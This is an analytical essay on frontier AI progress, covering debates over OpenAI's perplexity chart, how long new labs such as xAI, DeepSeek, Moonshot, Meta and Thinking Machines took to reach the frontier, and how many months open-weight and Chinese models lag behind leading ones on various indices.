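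Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The scores then improve from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large drop by GPT-6.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

This is consistent with many releases being built on a few base models, but a flat score does not mean that OpenAI had stopped pretraining new ones. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a substantial run. A lab may pretrain a new base model that is cheaper to run or can handle images, and neither improvement would lower its perplexity on text.

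The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same text into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token would carry more of the text and be harder to predict. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, which would cancel more than half of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This could hide a real gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

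The test text is also narrow. It comes from OpenAI's internal code, so adding more or better code to the training data can improve the score without making the model better at other things. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, partly because there is little test data.

Other objections apply to perplexity in general. It does not measure whether a model can complete a task, and a low score does not prove accuracy, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity also misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Scores from different labs are usually not comparable because the labs use different tokenizers and test texts. Microsoft is an exception because it has OpenAI's tokenizer and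 could use the same test. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

No one knows the lowest possible score either. Even a perfect model could not predict all text with certainty, so log-perplexity cannot fall to zero. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3. The size of the 2026 improvement is therefore uncertain even if every number on the chart is right.

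The recent drop is still hard to dismiss, because the tokenizer change came long before it, but the drop is weak evidence that projects have become shorter. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. Work that took years can produce several better base models within a few months of one another. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

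## How long have new labs taken to reach the frontier?

An established lab can start a project with an earlier base model, experienced staff and chips that are already running. A new lab has to get all of these first. xAI took 28 months from its founding in March 2023 to release Grok 4 in July 2025, its first model to come close to the best at the time. The table compares that time with ten other cases, including five labs that had no frontier model when last checked.

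| Lab | Start | First major model | First frontier model and measure | Months | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 (top ECI score) | About 38 | Founders from OpenAI |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 (close to the ECI trend) | 28 | Elon Musk's money and fame |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 | R1, January 2025 (close to the ECI trend) | 18 | A hedge fund's chips, money and engineers |
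| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | Kimi chatbot, October 2023 | Kimi K3, July 2026 (third on the Artificial Analysis index) | 40 | Experienced language-model researchers |
| Z.ai | 2019 | GLM-130B, 2022 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 (above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index) | About 84 | A university research group |
| Meta (restart) | Mid-2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark, April 2026 (fourth on the Artificial Analysis index) | 9 | Data centres, cash and the Llama models |
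| Microsoft AI (restart) | March 2024 | MAI-1-preview, August 2025 | None by July 2026 | 28+ | Data centres, cash and Inflection's team |
| Inflection | 2022 | Inflection-1, June 2023 | None before Microsoft hired most of its staff | Ended at about 24 | Well-known founders |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | None | None by October 2026 | 28+ | OpenAI's former chief scientist, $8 billion |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | None by November 2026 | 21+ | OpenAI's former technology chief, $2 billion |
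| Reflection | 2024 | An open-weight model | None by October 2026 | More than 21 | Founders from Google DeepMind |

A plus sign marks a clock that was still running at the last date with clear information.

The five new labs in the table that built a frontier model took between 18 months and about seven years. Even among the three founded in 2023, the slowest took twice as long as the fastest. Meta was much faster, but it did not start from nothing. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence have already taken longer than DeepSeek did, but not yet as long as Moonshot took to release Kimi K3.

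The rows do not all use the same measure. xAI and DeepSeek are compared with a straight line through the best ECI scores over time. Grok 4 was about one month behind that line at release, and R1 was just under two months behind. The 2026 arrivals are measured with the Artificial Analysis index.

### The five new labs that arrived

Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other researchers left OpenAI. The investment firm Radical Ventures treats Anthropic and OpenAI as the two proofs that a new team can reach the frontier. Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 by only 0.3 points on the ECI, far less than the uncertainty in either score, so it is safer to say that Anthropic matched GPT-4, which was then a year old.

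xAI reached the frontier with Grok 4 and then fell well behind. By July 2026 its Grok 4.3 stood at 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, when the leader had 60. SpaceX had bought the company in February, and it now goes by the name SpaceXAI. Grok 4.5 then gained 16 points in a single release, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). The new model was three times the size of its predecessor, at 1.5 trillion parameters. SpaceXAI trained it alongside the team from Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion, as Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reported.

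xAI's history is better read as one arrival after 28 months, a lapse, and a return a year later than as a five-month restart dating from the February purchase, because SpaceXAI kept its earlier models and data centres. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described both SpaceX and Meta as long stuck in the second tier before that summer.

DeepSeek was the fastest of the new labs, reaching the frontier 18 months after the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer made it a separate company in July 2023. High-Flyer had announced it as an AI research group that April, and counting from then gives 21 months. DeepSeek was about a year behind the ECI trend just before it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and under two months behind after it released R1 on 20 January 2025.

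R1 followed so quickly because DeepSeek did not have to pretrain again. The model is the same size as V3 and gets its extra ability mostly from reinforcement learning. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also credits careful engineering under American limits on chip exports. The timing helped too, because few competitors had caught up with the new method in the four months since OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

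Moonshot AI plausibly reached the frontier either 32 or 40 months after its founding, depending on which model counts. In November 2025, at 32 months, its Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, second in the world and just behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026, at 40 months. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third and judged it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) records that Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after the announcement, so counting to that date instead would barely change the figure.

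Both models look further behind the frontier on the ECI. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), a paper on the structure of models' reasoning, lists K2 Thinking at 146.0 and K3 at 157.4. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. If the frontier rose from there at 14 points a year, it stood at about 153.5 when K2 Thinking came out and about 163 when K3 did, which would put K2 Thinking a little over six months behind and K3 a little under five. On these figures, Moonshot has not reached the frontier by the standard that Grok 4 and R1 meet. The table still counts K3 because Artificial Analysis tested it directly against its rivals, whereas the frontier score of 163 is an extrapolation.

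Z.ai grew out of research at Tsinghua University in 2019 and reached the frontier in mid-June 2026 with GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. That was about 43 months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, close to Moonshot's time. Counting all seven years since 2019 overstates how long Z.ai took to catch up, because no chatbot had yet become a mass product in the first three. The same is true to a lesser extent of Anthropic, whose first two years also came before ChatGPT.

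### Does a better start explain a faster arrival?

DeepSeek had chips from its first day because High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 NVIDIA A100 processors for its own research. Many of the engineers who ran the cluster were also available. xAI had money but had to acquire its machines. This is consistent with DeepSeek taking 18 months and xAI taking 28, but there are too few cases to separate the effect of chips from the other differences between the two companies.

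Anthropic's founders probably knew more about training large models than any other founding team, but the company still took longer than DeepSeek or xAI. It started two years earlier, when much less was public about how to build such models. Labs founded after 2023 could copy methods that earlier labs had to work out. Kimi K3, for example, uses a form of attention that DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

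Money alone does not seem to be enough to reach the frontier. Radical Ventures calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years from OpenAI's founding to ChatGPT. Safe Superintelligence alone has raised more than that, though the comparison is not quite fair because the cost of competing has risen a great deal since 2022. Radical Ventures argues that guaranteed access to chips over several years is now harder to get than capital. It has an interest in making this argument because it invests in many of these companies, but the argument is consistent with the chipmaker NVIDIA being the most active strategic investor in the field.

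### Meta's restart

Meta had been releasing large language models since at least 2022. Its last open-weight generation, Llama 4, was poorly received when it came out in April 2025. The larger of the two models, Maverick, scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index and the smaller, Scout, scored 13. Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on test questions, which a former Meta executive publicly denied.

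The company then paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. According to Fortune (2026), Wang and Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI team from scratch as Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the reorganisation was turbulent for staff. The new lab released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that the lab spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining software and methods, including changes to the model architecture, optimiser and data selection. To check the new recipe, researchers trained a series of small models and found that it needed less than a tenth as much compute as Llama 4 Maverick's recipe to reach the same result.

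The lab also rebuilt its reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and penalize long reasoning. On some tests, such as competition mathematics problems, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems in far fewer tokens, and finally improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

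Meta deliberately kept this first model fairly small. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that Meta described Muse Spark as the first rung of a "scaling ladder", in which the lab validates its methods on each generation before training a larger one. This probably shortened the project, since a smaller model takes less time to train and a mistake wastes less time.

Meta already had much of what a new lab has to build. It had large data centres and was building another, Hyperion, for later models. Its engineers had trained several generations of Llama, and the new team could measure its progress against Llama 4. Meta's advertising business could pay for the Scale AI stake without outside investors. More than 1,000 physicians helped to prepare training data on health, which few start-ups could have arranged in their first months. A separate engineering unit was working on what an internal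 memo called a "data engine" to improve the models faster.

Nine months is therefore a fair estimate of how long a very rich company with an existing AI programme needed to replace its methods and much of its team. It is weak evidence of how long a company starting from nothing would need. If we count from the first Llama model in February 2023, Meta took about 38 months to reach the frontier, the same as Anthropic.

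Muse Spark's status as a frontier model is also debatable. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) called it Meta's first frontier-class model since Llama 4 and scored it 52, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It ranked second among the vision models Artificial Analysis had tested. Its weak point was agentic work, meaning long tasks carried out with tools. On GDPval-AA, which gives models chess-style ratings for office tasks, it reached 1,427, below GPT-5.4's 1,676 but above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1,320. Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and long tasks, and *Life After Llama* also found that the model trailed the leaders in both.

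The gap looked wider on later tests. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports that the April model scored 43 on the version of the index in use in July. GPT-5.4, which was already out when Muse Spark appeared, scored 51 on the same version. An eight-point gap to a model from the same spring makes it hard to argue that Muse Spark was at the frontier, at least for the kinds of work emphasised in the newer tests.

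Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 in July, and version 1.2 followed in August. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced that Meta had reached the frontier. The public version scored 61, tying with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and a version available only to partners scored 62. If Meta first reached the frontier with this release, the restart took 14 months instead of nine.

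### Microsoft AI and the end of Inflection

Microsoft had similar resources but took longer. Its restart began in March 2024, when it hired Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of the staff of Inflection to form Microsoft AI. Suleyman, Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded Inflection in 2022 and built a chatbot called Pi. Early that March, less than two weeks before the hiring, Inflection had announced Inflection-2.5, which the company said averaged more than 94 per cent of GPT-4's performance across its tests.

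Inflection's lab time has no end date and never will in the ordinary sense, because the company still exists but the team that might have reached the frontier now works elsewhere. It had come quite close, with a model slightly below GPT-4, but by then GPT-4 was a year old and Claude 3 Opus had just appeared, so the model was near the frontier but not on it. Someone with a looser definition could record Inflection as a success after 24 months.

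Microsoft AI released MAI-1-preview in August 2025 and later its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, built on the MAI-Base-1 run. In July 2026, 28 months after the restart, Microsoft was not among the six labs with a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. The perplexity of its newer MAI-2 Base suggests that Microsoft's pretraining, at least, is now strong.

The starting date is debatable here too. Microsoft announced a dedicated superintelligence team only in November 2025, and counting from then gives eight months instead of 28. Until then, it could sell OpenAI's models and had less need of its own. The contrast with Meta at least shows that data centres and money do not guarantee that a lab will reach the frontier within a year.

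### Labs that have not arrived

Thinking Machines is the best documented of the unfinished cases. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025, and it raised $2 billion that July. On 15 July 2026, 17 months after its founding, it released Inkling, an open-weight model it had trained from scratch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 but about a forty-fifth of Grok 4's.

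Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch, which made it the leading American open-weight model, according to *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 60 at the time. The index had changed by October. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Inkling then scored 25 on version 4.3.2, while the top five entries scored between 54 and 58 and the best open-weight models were also far ahead of Inkling, with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.

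Inkling looks closer to the frontier on the ECI. Its score of 148.5 is a little below GPT-5's, which puts it about a year behind the frontier at its release. It is 2.5 points above Kimi K2 Thinking, which had ranked second in the world eight months earlier. If Thinking Machines had released the same model in November 2025, some observers would have counted it as a frontier lab after nine months.

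However, the lab wanted Inkling to be a good base for the service it sells for adapting models to particular uses, and was not aiming for first place. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its statement that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that more powerful successors were already in training and that the last stage of Inkling's training had used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

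So far the successors have been small. Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion parameters, scored 31 in November, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5.0 of its index by then, as Raschka notes, so the rise from 25 to 31 does not measure how much the models improved.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is much harder to judge because it has published nothing. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Hetzner, 2024). It planned to build a safe superintelligence as its only product and release nothing before that. Gross left for Meta a year later, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy SSI.

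In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would invest in SSI and supply it with its newest chips, raising SSI's computing power tenfold. Sutskever said the company had research "worthy of scaling up", which implies that after two years SSI had not yet tested its ideas at full scale. In late August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a launch might be near, but none followed.

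FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, written in the autumn, puts SSI's funding at about $8 billion and its staff at roughly 50. It gives an 8 per cent chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026 and expects a frontier-class model in about April 2031. SSI is very secretive, and these judgements rest on little evidence. FutureSearch also thinks SSI might reach the frontier without telling the public. Its lab time, which ends with a release, would then keep running after it had reached the frontier.

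Unlike SSI, Reflection has released an open-weight model. FutureSearch found that the model was far behind both the leading closed models and the best open ones. It thinks Reflection has enough money and computing power to continue but may be bought before it catches up. Its median forecast for a frontier model from Reflection is October 2031.

These three are the best known of a much larger group. The Economist counted 29 research-led start-ups founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35 per cent had a commercial product. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 such labs and $40 billion raised over three years. It expects most of them never to reach the frontier, and sees absorption by a larger company or a sale in a narrower market as the usual outcome.

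Most of these labs should not be counted as failures in the table. AMI Labs is building models that learn to predict how an environment changes, Ineffable Intelligence is working on agents that learn from experience in simulations, and Discovery Loop wants to automate machine-learning experiments. None of the three set out to build a general-purpose language model of the usual kind, so their not having one is little evidence of how hard it is to build. But a table of only famous labs undercounts failures, because it is unlikely to include a start-up that tried to build a frontier model and quietly gave up.

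### How a stricter definition changes the record

When the leaders are far apart, a model can rank high and still be well behind the best one. A stricter test than rank is how many points a model trailed the best model by on the day it came out. The table gives this gap for the releases of summer 2026, using the version of the Artificial Analysis index that was current at each launch.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Leader's score | Gap | Months since start |
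|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July | 54 | 60 | 6 | 40 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | 60 | 9 | 12 |
| Inkling | July | 41 | 60 | 19 | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 57 | 60 | 3 | 40 |
| Grok 4.6 | August | 61 | 63 | 2 | 41 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, public version | September | 61 | 66 | 5 | 14 |

If a frontier model must score within five points of the leader, Meta still reaches the frontier in April 2026, when Muse Spark scored 52 and the two leading models scored 57. Its restart is then the fastest success in the record. If the cutoff is three points, Moonshot and SpaceXAI still reach the frontier, but Meta does not do so in this period, and its restart is an unfinished case.

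A fixed cutoff can also mislead, because applying it in a single month can exclude a lab that is merely between releases. Six labs had passed the 50-point line by July 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini models were below it, though few people would say that Google had stopped being a frontier developer. By early September, its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59, two points below the public version of Muse Spark 1.3.

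A combined score can also rise while a model gets worse on one measure. Grok 4.5 answered 52 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly, up from 35 per cent for Grok 4.3, but its hallucination rate, which is roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it cannot give the right one, rose from 25 to 54 per cent. Kimi K3's rate rose from 39 to 51 per cent. If the definition of the frontier required a model to be near the best on reliability as well as ability, both arrivals could therefore be dated later.

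Another strict test requires a lab to stay at the frontier. xAI fails it because a year passed between Grok 4 and Grok 4.5. DeepSeek also fails, because its V4 Pro scored 44 in July 2026, 16 points behind the leader, although an updated version from August reached 155.3 on the ECI, only about two points below Kimi K3. Mistral, a French lab founded in 2023, came within about five months of the ECI trend in July 2024 but was almost 18 months behind by February 2026.

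In the narrowest count, one commentator considers only chatbots without reasoning training and concludes that Anthropic alone caught up with OpenAI, in about a year and a half. The 38 months in the table are measured between different start and end points. The commentator starts when the idea of such a chatbot had clearly proved worthwhile, which fits the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and ends with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Anthropic released that model about 41 months after its founding.

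On this view even Google needed more than two years, and its first credible frontier chatbot was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already had reasoning training. xAI's Grok 4 is left out of the count for the same reason, and DeepSeek's R1 would be too. The ECI, however, places Google slightly ahead of the frontier trend in May 2024, a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The claim that only Anthropic caught up therefore depends on a judgement of overall quality that differs from the index. The year and a half is still useful for estimating how long an existing team takes to catch up once it knows what to build, which is different from lab time.

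## How long do rivals take to match a given model?

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model trailed the American leaders on the ECI but beat everything that had been public in January. A lab can match last winter's best model in this way without ever reaching the frontier. To measure the lag, an analyst takes the follower's score and looks back for the earliest date on which a leading model had reached it:

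lag = follower's release date − earliest date on which a leader scored at least as high

Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 157.3. OpenAI had passed that level on 5 March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6, which puts K3 4.4 months behind. This slightly understates the lag, because GPT-5.4 Pro was the better model. The previous leader, GPT-5.3 Codex, came out on 5 February and scored 156.2, slightly below K3. Counting from that date gives 5.3 months, and the true lag is probably between the two figures.

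The scores themselves are uncertain. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to about 26 days. The 90 per cent interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. A straight line through the leaders' scores reaches those values in early December 2025 and mid-April 2026, so the lag could be between three and seven months.

This calculation measures past delays, but governments and companies often care more about how long followers will need to match today's best model. Averaging the finished cases gives too low an estimate because it leaves out the levels that no follower has reached yet, which probably include the ones that will take longest to match.

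### Why a fixed level is easier to match than the frontier

Matching an existing model takes less progress than catching up with the frontier, because the frontier keeps moving. Epoch AI gets its figure of 14 points a year by fitting a straight line to the 13 models that led the index on release between September 2024 and June 2026. At that rate, a developer eight points behind today's best model needs to gain eight points to match it, but 22 to be level with the leaders in a year's time.

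A follower has to improve quickly just to keep up. Moonshot's score rose by about 11 points in the eight months between Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, but the trend line rose by almost 10, so Moonshot's gap to the line shrank only from 7.5 points to 6.1. A follower that improved exactly as fast as the leaders would match each of their models after the same delay and never catch up.

Followers also know that the level can be reached, and often roughly how, which saves them some of the research.

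### GPT-3 and its followers

Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, an early attempt to measure such delays, examined nine language models, including GPT-3. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 openly took 23 months and ended in May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B.

The two figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. The Gopher figure measures how soon a rich rival lab could have a better model of its own design. The OPT-175B figure measures how soon researchers elsewhere could run a comparable model themselves, since Meta let them download it after an approval process. The two figures also use different kinds of dates. Cottier counted to the date when DeepMind produced Gopher. Counting to its publication a year later would have given a lag of 19 months.

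Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its developer had trained it from scratch with the same architecture as the original and its results on the same benchmarks were within 2 per cent of the original's. He at first counted OPT-175B as a replication, but later wrote that he probably would not if he were starting the project again.

If OPT-175B is excluded, 23 months is only a lower bound on the lag. The only other explicit attempt Cottier knew of, by the volunteer group EleutherAI, had not succeeded. In mid-November 2022 he was 90 per cent confident that nobody could yet freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and Z.ai had made public that August, came very close. The lag for an openly available equivalent therefore ranges from just under two years to more than 29 months, depending on what counts as equivalent.

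### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, which was 130 days (4.3 months) later. OpenAI released the full version of o1 between those dates, though people often cite the 130 days as the time DeepSeek needed to match o1.

On the ECI, R1 scores 139.7, four points above o1-preview but three below the full o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December 2024. The formula above gives R1 a lag of only 34 days because o1 was the first leading model to pass R1's score. A range of 34 to 130 days is too wide to be much use, so R1's distance from the trend line, about two months, is a better guide.

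Matching the full o1 took longer. DeepSeek's updated R1 came within a point of it on 28 May 2025, after 5.3 months. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking was clearly ahead of it on 25 July, after 7.2 months. DeepSeek took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Chinese labs took about seven to beat the full o1.

### Measurements since 2025

Most recent studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI has published several such studies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking ability. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just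 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser.

| Followers | What the tests measure | Date of data | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | General capability (ECI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | General capability (ECI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
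| Open-weight models | General capability (ECI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability (CAISI's own measure) | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models | Length of tasks completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |

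The top two rows cover almost the same period and use the same index, but one lag is twice the other. The 3.5-month figure, which Epoch AI rounded to three in its headline, is the average time open models took to reach each ECI score after the leaders did. Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after 14 months with a score of 125 against 126. The 90 per cent interval for the average is 1.1 to 5.3 months.

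For the comparison with China, Epoch AI measured the lag day by day instead. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. An average over days includes the long waits between releases. The longest wait ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 after 14 months. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. On Epoch AI's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

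For a few weeks in the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This reduced the open-weight lag to zero but not the Chinese lag, because Llama is an open-weight model but not a Chinese one.

In hacking, AISI found a shorter lag on short tasks than on long ones. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 tasks that each test a particular skill. AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole computer networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it plans badly over long periods.

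AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's October figure of 6 to 7 months does not show that the gap has widened again, because it comes from a different index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that this index is built from about fifteen public benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can write working exploits.

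### Why an eight-point gap became a four-month lag

Epoch AI's numbers for early 2026 look inconsistent. The best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 8 points on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the lag should be

8 / 14 = 0.57 years ≈ 7 months

but Epoch AI reports four months. Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when one model has matched another.

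For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It drew many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score for each sample. An open model counted as matching an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

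On 28 May, Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model, at 151.60, and GPT-5.5 Pro led the index at 159.35. The gap of 7.75 points was close to the average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had been the first leading model to score above K2.6, on 18 November 2025. If K2.6 must outscore a model to match it, its lag starts on that date.

K2.6 could plausibly have beaten GPT-5.2 Pro in at least 5 per cent of the samples, because GPT-5.2 Pro was only 2.6 points ahead and both scores are uncertain by several points. If it did, the lag would start on 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead from GPT-5.2 Pro.

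| Method | Lag starts | Lag on 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the gap of 7.75 points by 14 points a year | | 6.6 months |
| Require a higher score than the earlier leader | 18 November 2025 | 6.3 months |
| Accept a statistical tie with GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 February 2026 | 3.7 months |

Epoch AI's average over the whole period rises from four months to six if the open model must score higher rather than tie. The rule on ties therefore explains about two months of the three-month difference. The remaining month may come mostly from rounding and from scores jumping at each release instead of rising smoothly.

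Six months is the better figure for most forecasts. The four-month figure comes from a looser rule, which counts a model as a match when a test fails to show that it is worse, even though this doesn't show that it is as good. The looser rule can also make the lag appear shorter for a model with few benchmark results, because its score is so uncertain that it can tie with more of the earlier leaders. The four-month figure is still useful for judging how early a match could plausibly have happened, which matters to a company preparing for attacks by people using open models, for example.

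The choice of rule also helps explain why CAISI's figure of eight months is double Epoch AI's. On the ECI, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores between o3-pro and GPT-5, which puts it 8.5 to 10.4 months behind, roughly in line with CAISI's figure. But another open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, had come out four days earlier with a slightly higher score, and its lag at release was five to six and a half months.

### Public and private tests

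Epoch AI's average may still be too short if makers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions.

A separate study used 17 benchmarks to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each benchmark, the study set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and timed how long an open model took to cross each one after a closed model had. This gave about 110 usable intervals. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

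Tuning to public tests probably explains part of the gap, but how much is uncertain. Private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. All three benchmarks that the study classed as reasoning were also private, so some of the gap could reflect weaker reasoning in open models. Some closed models may also have had an unfair advantage that made them look further ahead than they were. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

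The comparison also required a good deal of judgement, because few benchmarks test every major model. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold sooner, and the authors overruled some. The finding that private tests show a longer lag seems fairly solid, but the factor of two is much less certain.

The measured lag also does not reflect whether users can run the follower's model on their own hardware, and many cannot. Mozilla's estimate compares models rented over the internet. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists at least 64 processors for serving it. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single GPU was 23 points behind. Mozilla advocates for open models, and its technology chief described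 its report as partly advocacy.

### Where Kimi K3 stands

Kimi K3 seemed at first to have ended the lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces, in tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a lag of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

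The measured lag depends heavily on the index. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) places K3 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Those models were 49 and 37 days older, so K3's lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, an early estimate of K3's score gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI's later score gave the same range.

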